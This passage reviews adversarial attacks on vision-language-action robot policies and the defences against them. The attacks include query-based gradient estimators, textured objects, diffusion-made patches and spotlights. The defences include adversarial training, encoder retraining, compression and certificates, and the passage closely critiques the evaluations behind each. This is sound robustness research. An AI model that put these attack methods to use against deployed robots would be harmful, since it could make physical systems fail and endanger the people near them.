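Smoothing helps when the loss changes in jumps. If the loss is 0 below some pixel value and 1 above it, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so backpropagation gives the attacker no direction to follow. If the pixel is 0.05 below the jump and σ is 0.1, about 31 percent of the Gaussian samples around it lie above the jump, and the smoothed loss has a slope of 3.5. An attacker who sees only OpenVLA's chosen actions has a loss of this kind, since an action stays the same until a different bin becomes the most probable. As with the step in a central difference, σ must be large enough to change the output but small enough that the smoothed slope still reflects the loss near the image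 under attack.

Both estimators reached adversarial testing in 2018. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used NES to attack image classifiers with a limited number of queries, and Uesato and colleagues recommended SPSA for testing defences whose gradients might make PGD unreliable. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) still uses SPSA for this check, on classifiers that compare each image with stored training examples. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that the other models do not mask their gradients. An SPSA attack that beats PGD reveals a problem with PGD, but a weaker one is less conclusive because its gradient estimates may be too noisy. The paper used only 16 samples per estimate.

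### Less noise from the same queries

An attacker could halve the number of queries by dropping the second one in each pair and using L(x + σu)·u/σ. This is also unbiased for the smoothed gradient, but the constant part of the loss makes the estimate very noisy. Suppose there is one input, the loss is 5 at the current point, its slope is 1, and σ is 0.01. Each query gives (500 + u)u, which averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 500. Subtracting 5 from the loss first leaves u², which still averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 1.4.

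The number subtracted is called a baseline. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, showed that the same subtraction underlies a standard reinforcement-learning method, in which a policy tries random actions and compares each reward with a typical one. They borrowed two techniques from reinforcement learning: using the average of recent losses as the baseline instead of a single query at the current point, and reusing old queries in each new estimate.

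They tested both changes in a black-box attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, averaging over five runs with each of two update rules. With the first rule, the attack needed 2,330 iterations before the changes, 1,240 with the averaged baseline and 856 with both. With the second, it needed 6,530, 3,260 and 1,100. Together, the changes reduced the number of iterations by a factor of 2.7 with the first rule and 5.9 with the second. Reused queries come from points the attack has already left, so the estimate lags behind the current gradient. The lag matters little if the steps are small, but a robot's camera image also changes between decisions, and the digit test did not include such changes.

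In *VLA-ZO*, Kim, Kim and Gong (2026) applied the two-query estimator to π0.5, starting both queries in a pair from the same random draw. They used the estimator to adapt the model's weights to new camera positions, not to attack the model. They avoided backpropagation because it may need more memory than a robot's computer has. Average success was 48.3 percent without adaptation, 58.2 percent with 16 random directions per update and 63.6 percent with 64.

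Yang et al. also made the method 26 to 33 times faster by running the vision and language part of the model once and reusing its output. This worked because they changed only weights in the action part. An attacker who perturbs the image can't reuse the output, because every query changes the input to the vision part.

### Searching fewer dimensions

The share of FGSM's gain that one pair achieves depends on how many values the attacker varies independently. If the attacker changes an 84 by 84 image in 4 by 4 blocks like those in *DeepSearch*, separately for each colour, the number of values falls from 21,168 to 1,323. If the slopes within each block are equal, one pair then achieves 2.2 percent of FGSM's gain, four times as much as without blocks.

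If the slopes within a block have random signs, one pair still achieves 0.55 percent, but even the best possible pattern of blocks achieves only about 20 percent of FGSM's gain, however many queries the attacker makes. Blocks are therefore a good choice when the attacker makes few queries but can be a poor one when it makes many.

*AdvSplat* (2026) restricts the search to smooth patterns rather than blocks. It runs NES on the low-frequency components of an image, sums the results into a pixel gradient, and takes sign steps within an L-infinity bound. It attacks a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, but the same search would work on a robot's camera image.

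### Yang and colleagues' textured object

Yang and colleagues attacked two VLAs, π0 and RDT, in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. π0 uses flow matching, and RDT is a diffusion model with 1.2 billion weights. The attacker adds an object with a computed surface pattern to the scene and changes nothing else. The pattern has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values.

The loss depends on whole rollouts. It combines four terms:

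- whether the robot fails a task it would otherwise complete (weight 0.45)
- how far the hand strays from its path without the object, with later steps counting for more (0.30)
- how sharply the hand changes direction from step to step (0.20)
- a penalty on extreme colours and rough patterns (0.05)

Each query therefore requires at least one complete simulated rollout. Estimating a single gradient would take 98,304 rollouts with central differences, but takes two with SPSA. The loss includes a colour penalty that uses the L-infinity norm to discourage extreme values in the pattern, but this penalty does not bound the change to the camera image.

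Yang et al. chose 13 of the simulator's 50 tasks, such as opening a laptop and picking up two bottles, and ran 500 iterations for each combination of model and task. Easy scenes have a clean tabletop, while hard scenes have random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects. The table gives the average success rates as printed in the paper, then the averages recomputed from the 13 task results.

| Model and scenes | No object | With object | Printed drop | Recomputed averages |
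|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, easy | 75.1% | 36.4% | 39.9 | 76.7% to 36.8% |
| RDT, easy | 57.1% | 25.7% | 32.3 | 59.5% to 27.2% |
| π0, hard | 35.4% | 1.9% | 33.8 | 35.7% to 1.8% |
| RDT, hard | 33.5% | 2.1% | 31.2 | 33.2% to 2.0% |

The printed drops don't equal the differences between the printed averages, which are 38.7 points for π0 and 31.4 for RDT in easy scenes. The drops do match the results for individual tasks, so the mistake is in the averages, and it is too small to affect the conclusion.

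Yang and colleagues interpret the near-zero success rates in hard scenes as greater vulnerability. But the drops in percentage points are no larger than in easy scenes, and the rates end near zero mainly because they start much lower. On one task, π0 succeeded only 6 percent of the time in hard scenes before the object appeared, so its rate could not fall by more than 6 points.

### How much of the drop is due to the pattern?

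The experiments include no control with a plain or randomly patterned object. Such a control matters because these models are easily disturbed. Even without an attack, moving from easy to hard scenes lowers π0's success rate by about 40 points, as much as the adversarial object does in easy scenes.

Another experiment, in which Yang and colleagues computed patterns with only one term of the loss, provides an indirect control. The weakest pattern used only the changes of direction and, in easy scenes, lowered success by 8.2 points for RDT and 11.6 for π0. If a plain object does no more harm than one with this pattern, the full attack's pattern accounts for at least 24 of the 32 points RDT lost and 28 of the 40 π0 lost. The pattern therefore probably matters a lot, though a direct test would have been easy to run.

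The deviation measurements also lack a control. The robot's hand strayed by an average of 19 to 27 percent of the distance between the start and end of its normal path. Both models generate actions from random numbers, so two rollouts without the object would also differ. Yang and colleagues do not report by how much.

The signs of two loss terms are also unclear. The update lowers the loss, but as printed, one term rises when the robot's hand strays from its path and the other rises when the robot fails its task. Minimizing these terms would make the pattern protect the robot, so the code presumably uses the opposite signs.

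It is also unclear how often the step c shrinks. It starts at 0.01 and is repeatedly multiplied by 0.95. If this happens at every iteration and colours run from 0 to 1, c falls below half an 8-bit step after 32 iterations. After that, the simulated camera would record almost the same image for both queries, so chance differences between rollouts would dominate the estimate, and dividing by an ever smaller c would magnify them. The step therefore probably shrinks less often than once per iteration.

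Yang and colleagues say that the optimisation took about a week on one A100 GPU, but they don't make clear whether this covers one combination of model and task or all 26. At two rollouts per iteration, one combination needs 1,000 rollouts and all 26 need 26,000. The week more plausibly covers all 26, because that works out to 23 seconds per rollout, compared with ten minutes if it covers only one.

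"Universal" also has a narrow meaning here. The object works across the 13 tasks and two models used to compute it, but Yang and colleagues did not test it on any others. They also tested it on a physical robot with five of the same tasks, where average success fell from 60.2 to 28.4 percent for π0 and from 43.2 to 17.6 percent for RDT. For each model and task, the drop was between 79 and 84 percent of the drop in simulation. Those ten ratios are surprisingly close together, because even with 100 trials per condition, each drop on the real robot would have a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points, enough to scatter the ratios far more widely. The paper does not report the number of trials, so these results need replication.

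### Were the gradients really unavailable?

Yang and colleagues justify SPSA by describing the internal gradients of diffusion-based VLAs as inaccessible. This was a choice of threat model, since both models have public weights and the team ran them on its own GPU. Tae and Lee backpropagated through all ten of π0's flow steps.

A better reason for using SPSA is that the loss depends on the simulator. Backpropagating from task failure to the pattern would require gradients through the policy, the renderer and the physics at every step of a rollout. SPSA treats all of this as a single function, so it can optimise task failure directly. Most white-box attacks instead optimise the error in a single action, which may not lead to task failure.

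The signal from task failure is weak, though, because success is either 0 or 1 and a change of 0.01 in the pattern's colours will seldom alter the outcome. Most pairs should give no difference on this term, and many of the differences will be due to chance. Even so, the term was the most important in their tests. Leaving it out reduced RDT's drop in easy scenes from 32.3 to 18.6 points.

An L-infinity attack could run PGD on the camera image with the same estimator in place of the gradient, but Yang and colleagues' results don't show how well this would work. Their pattern can take any colour, while a perturbation limited to 8/255 depends on many small changes in the right directions, which are hardest to get from a noisy estimate.

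### DURA: queries through a diffusion model

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, search a smaller space and use far more queries per step. Their attack, DURA, computes a patch that pushes the robot towards a chosen action, such as standing still. It starts from an ordinary picture with noise added and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in steps. The model works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and the attack shifts the latent slightly in a harmful direction after each step.

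To find that direction, the attacker makes K noisy copies of the latent, decodes each into a patch and sees which actions the policy takes. The estimate is

ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ (Lₖ − b) · √α/√(1 − α) · uₖ,

where Lₖ is the squared distance from the chosen action, b a baseline, uₖ the noise in copy k, and α sets how much noise the copies contain. This is the one-sided estimator with a baseline, applied to the latent instead of the pixels. The attacker needs only the robot's actions, not its probabilities. With K = 2,048 and 100 updates, one patch takes 204,800 queries.

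Han and colleagues also ran NES directly on the patch's pixels with the same number of queries, and included the control that Yang and colleagues did not run. The table shows the share of simulated rollouts that failed, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture as patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| NES on pixels | 42.3% | 31.3% |
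| DURA with queries | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA with gradients | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 percentage points. Patches made by running NES on pixels raised it by less than 3 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. In two of the four suites, these patches caused fewer failures than the ordinary picture. DURA's patches raised the failure rate by 46 points more than the ordinary picture did, so DURA's success is due mainly to its search.

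The comparison does not show how much of DURA's advantage comes from having fewer dimensions. In a widely used type of latent diffusion model, the latent has 48 times fewer values than the image, which could make each query about seven times as effective. But changing the latent also produces large, coherent changes to the image, which may be more likely to alter an action than fine pixel noise.

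A further test suggests that a shortage of queries was not why NES failed. When Han and colleagues raised K from 128 to 2,048, the failure rate under DURA rose from 49 to 100 percent, while under NES it stayed between 40 and 48 percent. Sixteen times as many queries should make an averaged estimate four times as accurate. The flat result suggests that the NES estimates contained almost no signal, perhaps because the pixel changes were too small to alter OpenVLA's chosen bins. A larger search radius might have helped. The DURA figures in this test probably come from the Spatial suite alone, since DURA's average over all four suites at K = 2,048 was 86 percent.

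DURA has no pixel bound either, although it keeps the patch looking natural.

### Query attacks with a true pixel bound

Very few published query attacks on VLAs respect an L-infinity budget. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* includes one as a secondary check on a mathematical bound. It runs Square Attack, a random search method included in AutoAttack, on OpenVLA with a budget of 8/255 and 200 queries per image. Square Attack changes a square region of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves, so it doesn't estimate a gradient. It needs the model's output probabilities, which a deployed robot may not expose.

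Across the four LIBERO suites, Square Attack moved the seven-number action by an average distance of 0.40 to 0.58. Ten-step PGD moved it by 0.72 at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of Square Attack's budget, and by 0.92 at 16/255. The paper's text describes Square Attack's shift as the larger one, but its figures show the opposite. The paper gives no task success rate under Square Attack, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have failed.

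No published experiment measures how often a bounded SPSA or NES attack makes a VLA fail. Among experiments with complete rollouts, the closest is Li and colleagues' query attack on a world-action model, which did only somewhat more damage than random noise.

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence on smaller policies that control simulated robots from a single 84 by 84 colour image. The attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table gives the average reward over ten random seeds. SimBA tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that help the attack.

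| Task | No attack | PGD, white-box | Square Attack | SimBA | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 183 | 52 | 2 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 752 | 69 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 258 | 33 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 871 | 3 | 0 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 652 | 5 | 1 |

Square Attack used 202 queries per step and SimBA 400, about one percent or less of what full central differences would take. SimBA still removed more than 90 percent of the reward on every task, so an attacker apparently doesn't need most of FGSM's theoretical gain to make such policies fail. But SimBA also beat white-box PGD on four of the five tasks, which suggests the PGD attack used a poor loss or too few steps. The comparison also lacks a random-noise baseline.

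SEBA queries the policy only during training. It uses 800,000 queries and 160,000 simulator steps to learn a network that produces a perturbation for each image. After training it needs no queries, so it could keep up with a moving robot. At 100 queries a second, SimBA and Square Attack would be too slow, since each would need at least two seconds per decision.

Most other black-box work on VLAs changes something other than individual pixels. *Eva-VLA* (2025) searches over lighting, object positions and patches with an evolution strategy, which repeatedly samples candidates and shifts its sampling towards the most harmful ones. *SABER* (2026) edits the written instruction. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) computes patches on the public vision-language model that the VLA is built on, so it needs no queries to the robot's policy.

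## Training against the attack: defences for vision-language-action models

Most of the attacks in the last three sections targeted policies that had not been trained to resist them. Mądry and colleagues defended classifiers by training them on new attacks computed at every training step. Each step of such an attack on a VLA requires another pass through a network with billions of weights, so developers use only a few attack steps, retrain only part of the model, or replace the computed attack with random disturbances. How robust the resulting model appears depends heavily on how they test it.

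### Two attacks in every training step

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned π0 with PGD perturbations to both its images and its actions. An unrelated 2025 method, also called *RobustVLA*, uses reinforcement learning instead.

The image attack adds a perturbation η to the camera images and raises the model's own flow-matching loss,

‖v(x_τ, τ, o + η) − (a − n)‖²,

where x_τ is the usual mixture of the demonstrated action a and random noise n. It takes three steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The action attack adds δ to the demonstrated action, so the network has to fit a + δ instead of a. It takes three steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.03, for commands that run from −1 to 1. Training minimises the sum of the clean loss and the two attacked losses, with equal weights.

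The image attack is weak because its three steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, while the allowed range is 16/255 wide. If the starting noise is uniform, only 37.5 percent of pixels start close enough to reach the edge the attack pushes them towards.

Each training step needs nine forward and backward passes instead of one: one for the clean loss, three for each of the two attacks, and one for each attacked loss. It would need many more if the attacks went through the whole chain of flow steps, but the training loss uses a single random flow time. The action attack doesn't change the image or instruction, so the code could run the vision and language part of the model once and reuse its output. The image attack can't reuse that output, because its gradient has to pass back through the entire model to the pixels.

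A backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, which take up much of the memory. PGD can discard these values after each step, so running more steps need not take more memory, although Guo and colleagues warn that it does.

To save memory elsewhere, they updated all the weights only in the action expert, the 300-million-weight part of π0 that predicts velocities. They adapted the vision and language part with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Updating the weights then takes less memory, but the attack's gradient must still be backpropagated just as far to reach the pixels.

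### What the action attack penalises

Guo and colleagues interpret the action attack as a penalty on outliers, the demonstrations that the model fits badly. The algebra suggests otherwise. Let r be the error in one number of the predicted velocity, and ignore the small effect of δ on the network's input. The worst δ enlarges the error by the full budget ε, so the squared loss becomes

(|r| + ε)² = r² + 2ε|r| + ε².

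The added penalty grows only linearly with the error. With ε = 0.03, an error of 0.3 raises the loss from 0.09 to about 0.109, while an error of 0.01 raises it from 0.0001 to 0.0016. The attack therefore increases the pressure to remove small errors proportionally more than large ones.

Before each image attack, the method also applies an ordinary disturbance, such as blur or a reworded instruction. It chooses the one with the highest value of

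average reward + √(log n / times chosen),

where n is the number of training steps so far and the reward is how much the disturbance raises the loss. After 100 steps, a disturbance with a reward of 0.5 that the method has chosen 50 times scores 0.80. One with a reward of 0.1 that it has chosen five times scores 1.06, so the method tries the second again. The printed pseudocode gives the reward the opposite sign, which would favour the mildest disturbance, so the code presumably differs. Training without this selection rule lowered average success under disturbance from 76.6 to 69.3 percent.

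### Seventeen disturbances and no attacker

Guo and colleagues tested the model on LIBERO under 17 disturbances. The table shows the average success rate for each type of disturbance. The middle columns show models trained with only one half of the method.

| Disturbance | π0 | Action half only | Input half only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Images (6 types) | 62.6% | 62.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
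| Actions (5) | 44.5% | 52.8% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 88.5% |
| All 17 | 62.6% | 64.8% | 71.7% | 76.6% |

The full method lowered clean success by half a percentage point and raised success under disturbance by 14 points, with most of the gain on image disturbances. Guo and colleagues argue that robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to others, and point out that the action half of the method alone raised success with dead pixels from 20.8 to 40.8 percent. But it lowered success under colour changes, rotation and shifts, so the average for images did not improve. Training on inputs did raise success under action noise, but only by 4 points.

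None of the 17 disturbances is optimised against the model, so these results are little guide to how it would perform against an attacker who computes gradients. Some of the disturbances are much larger than the training budget. The Gaussian pixel noise has a standard deviation of 70 out of 255, almost nine times the PGD budget. Under this noise, the defended model succeeded in 93.8 percent of rollouts, compared with 51.4 percent for π0. However, training included ordinary disturbances as well as PGD. Under pushes on the arm, which Guo and colleagues identify as absent from training, success rose only from 37.1 to 40.8 percent.

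The defended model succeeded in only 42.3 percent of rollouts with a constant error of 0.03 in every command, even though this error is within the action budget, at its maximum. The training attack changes the target action that the policy has to learn, whereas this error is added after the policy has chosen its command. The policy can respond only when the next image shows the arm in the wrong place.

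The same study found undefended π0 hard to disturb, but Tae and Lee called that robustness largely illusory after breaking the model with a patch aimed at the first flow step. A convincing test of the defended π0 would use their first-step loss with whole-image perturbations at several budgets. Testing at one budget can mislead. When Tae and Lee limited how far their patch could move from its starting colours, it broke no more than 8.2 percent of π0's successful rollouts at limits of 0.05 or less on a 0 to 1 scale, but 97 percent at 0.1.

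Others use the term "adversarial training" for defences against physical interference. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, and used adversarial training to make VLAs more robust to them.

### Retraining only the image encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid most of the cost by leaving the language model and action head out of training. Their attack computes a patch that pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values and disturbs how they match the words of the instruction. The defence then trains the encoder E to minimise

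½‖E(o) − E₀(o)‖² + ½‖E(o with patch) − E₀(o)‖²,

where E₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, so the rest of the model still understands them. The second term pulls the features of a patched image back to those of the clean one.

Each training step includes only one attack step of 2/255, which adds little computation. The patch carries over from one training step to the next and is reset only every 1,000 steps. Since a pixel can go from black to white in 128 steps, the attack has ample time to develop between resets.

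The table gives OpenVLA's failure rate, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Attack on features | 100% | 65.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' expected-action loss | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' direction loss | 97.4% | 61.4% |

Retraining made random patches almost harmless and gave some protection against two attacks not used in it. The robot still failed in most rollouts under each of the three optimised patches, and in 91.2 percent of rollouts on the Long suite under the attack on features. All the patches measured 50 by 50 pixels in training and testing, so the results don't show what a larger one would do. Xu and colleagues also don't say in the main text whether they recomputed the patches on the retrained encoder, which can make a large difference.

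### Carrying a defence to other tasks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, measured that difference while testing a cheaper way to protect new tasks. Developers often fine-tune a separate copy of a VLA for each group of tasks, and each copy would normally need its own adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues retrained the encoders of two copies with the method above and subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

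Δ = θ_robust − θ_original.

They then added this update to the encoder of a third copy, which had learned other tasks. This works only if the copies share an architecture and starting weights, so that each number in Δ corresponds to the same weight in both networks.

The updates from the Spatial and Object suites were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.09. Averaging two perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a vector 71 percent as long. The averaged update had a length of 7.8, while the two original updates had a mean length of 10.6, so Zhang and colleagues multiplied the averaged update by 1.35 to restore its length.

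The table shows success on OpenVLA-OFT with a patch in each of its two camera views. "Fixed" patches come from the undefended model. The attacker optimised "recomputed" patches again on the defended model, with the same number of steps.

| Defence | Goal, fixed | Goal, recomputed | Long, fixed | Long, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Average of the two updates | 76.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
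| Average, length restored | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Encoder retrained on the suite itself | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

Restoring the update's length helped under both kinds of patch, and the transferred update protected the model about as well as 50,000 steps of retraining on the suite itself. Success without a patch stayed within a percentage point of the original. But a longer update sometimes did worse. Adding the two updates at full length lowered success under fixed patches to 74.2 percent on Goal and 54.4 percent on Long.

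Adapting the attack mattered most on the Long suite, where success with the retrained encoder fell from 85.2 percent under the old patches to 43.8 percent under the adapted ones. Reusing the old patches would have missed nearly three quarters of the failures that the adapted ones caused. Attacking one camera at a time would also have understated the vulnerability of the undefended model, which succeeded in 68.4 percent of Long rollouts with a patch in the main view and 48.2 percent with one in the wrist view, but only 10.0 percent with patches in both.

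The protection barely extended to a patch attack that draws the model's attention away from relevant objects. On OpenVLA's Goal suite, task success with the transferred update was 59.2 percent under the attack on features and 2.0 percent under the attention attack. With updates from models trained using a defence designed to withstand attention attacks, the figures were 72.4 and 71.8 percent. A transferred update therefore inherits the weaknesses of its original defence as well as its protection.

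Zhang and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm on four tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. Printed patches lowered average success from 68.0 to 20.3 percent, and the transferred update raised it to 45.8 percent. Direct retraining reached 48.5 percent. With 400 trials behind each average, the gain from the transferred update is too large to be chance, but its gap from direct retraining could be. Under the study's general rule, the patches were generated on the undefended policy, so an attacker who targeted the defended policy would probably lower success further. The physical results also don't include the defended robot's success without a patch.

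### A defence that discards colour

A defence can damage abilities that the clean benchmark doesn't test. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked SmolVLA with a coloured spotlight. They used rollouts, not gradients, to search for the colour, height, intensity and width that made the robot fail. On LIBERO-Spatial, the attack cut success from 81.2 percent to zero, though random spotlights lowered it to 15.4 percent.

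They thought an exact search for the worst lighting would take too much computation during VLA training, so they trained on random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The model succeeded in 79.4 percent of rollouts under normal light and 78.8 percent under the optimised spotlight, so the defence seems to sacrifice little performance.

The model had learned to ignore colour, and it still succeeded in up to 90.5 percent of trials when the camera images were converted to grey. In another test, a real robot had to pick either a red or a blue ball on command, a task on which a robot that grasped perfectly but could not see colour would succeed about 50 percent of the time. Under normal light, models trained this way succeeded in at most 48.8 percent of trials, compared with 78.8 percent for undefended SmolVLA.

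Watanabe and colleagues fixed this by leaving hue out of the random changes. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95.0 percent of colour-dependent trials under normal light and 88.8 percent under the spotlight.

### Compressing the image first

A developer can try to clean each image before it reaches the policy, which avoids retraining. JPEG compression represents small blocks of an image as sums of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave, more coarsely at lower quality settings. This can erase the fine detail that an attack depends on.

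Tae and Lee tested compression against their patch on π0, measuring how many otherwise successful rollouts the patch broke. At a quality of 75 or more, the patch still broke 75 to 100 percent of them on the Spatial and Object suites. At 50 or less, it broke at most 12 percent on three of the four suites, but 16 to 21 percent on Long even at the lowest quality. Clean success ranged from 71 to 100 percent across the settings, so the robot still worked under compression.

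They then included the compression in the attack's optimisation. At JPEG quality 50, this raised the patch's success rate from 2 to 28.7 percent. That is still far below its success rate without compression, but a better-adapted attack might recover more. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so the result depends on how well the attacker approximates one in the backward pass, as in Athalye and colleagues' attacks on image-cleaning defences.

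### When an attack without gradients wins

Rounding also shows why a tester should try an attack that uses no gradients. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth, and the policy multiplies the result by 3 to get a command. A pixel of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and gives a command of 0.9. The slope at 0.34 is zero, so the gradient gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. An attacker who queries the policy with 0.36 gets a command of 1.2, after a change of only 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

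An attacker with the weights can also submit any query that an attacker without them can, so the best white-box attack must do at least as much damage as any query attack at the same budget. If a query attack does more damage, the white-box search missed a weakness that the query attack found. The cause may be a masked gradient, a poor loss or too few steps. To distinguish these causes, a tester can run the central-difference check described earlier, then rerun PGD with another loss and more restarts.

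A fair comparison uses the same images, budget and measure of success. For a flow-matching policy, it also uses the same starting noise.

A query attack's poorer performance is only weak evidence that a defence works, since the attack may just need more queries. The spotlight tests are similarly ambiguous. On LIBERO-Object, the colour-trained model succeeded in 93.2 percent of rollouts under the optimised light and 91.6 percent under random lights. Either no harmful setting existed for this model or the search failed to find one.

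### Smoothing and L-infinity guarantees

A certificate avoids this uncertainty by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change an output. Randomised smoothing, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), classifies many copies of an input with different Gaussian noise and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than

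σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the L2 norm can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.99 gives 2.33.

The guarantee becomes very small when converted to L-infinity. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 388ε. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers an L2 length of 0.58, which corresponds to an L-infinity budget of only 0.0015, less than half an 8-bit step. Covering 8/255 at the same p would take noise with a standard deviation of about 5.2, which would completely hide an image whose values run from 0 to 1.

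Smoothing also requires counting discrete labels, so it could certify an action bin in a token model, but a flow-matching model outputs continuous numbers that rarely repeat. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have certified image encoders with smoothing, but that certifying a whole model from input to output remains difficult.

Small policies can have true L-infinity certificates, as the Pong policy in the section on walking robots did.

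*CertVLA* offers a certificate for VLAs, but only against patches. It covers part of the image with one mask, computes an action, then checks that the action stays nearly the same when it adds each of the other masks in turn. The masks overlap so that any patch up to a certain size is hidden by at least one of them. With that mask added, the policy receives the same input as it would without the attack, so the accepted action must be close to one based on a clean, partly covered image. An L-infinity perturbation changes every pixel, so a mask could hide it only by covering the whole image.

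The checks are also slow. With 64 masks, one decision requires running the model at least 66 times, and more than 4,000 times if no action passes the checks until the end.

### Why a safe action is not a finished task

Suppose a certificate guarantees that an attack can shift each movement by at most 1 millimetre. Over 200 movements, the hand could drift by up to 20 centimetres if the policy never corrected it. A policy that receives new images may correct the drift, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this. It only limits the difference between the attacked action and the clean action at the robot's current position. If the attack has already pushed the robot somewhere the policy has never learned to handle, the clean action may also be wrong.

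*CertVLA* therefore certifies a rollout only if every decision in it passes the checks. If each decision independently had a 99 percent chance of passing, a rollout with 40 decisions would be certified only 67 percent of the time. The certificate covers only the robot's actions. To guarantee that the task succeeds, a developer would also have to show that every rollout whose actions stay within the tolerance succeeds, for the particular robot and task, including the physics.

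The table gives success under patch attacks on LIBERO, averaged over the four suites. The second column counts only successful rollouts that also received a certificate.

| Model | Success with the defence | Success with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

Each certificate applies only to the rollout that received it. A different patch could lead to a rollout in which some decision fails the checks, so the second column is not a guaranteed success rate against every patch. On a real arm, the defence raised π0.5's success under a printed patch from 4 of 10 trials to 6 of 10, and 3 of those 6 successes received a certificate.
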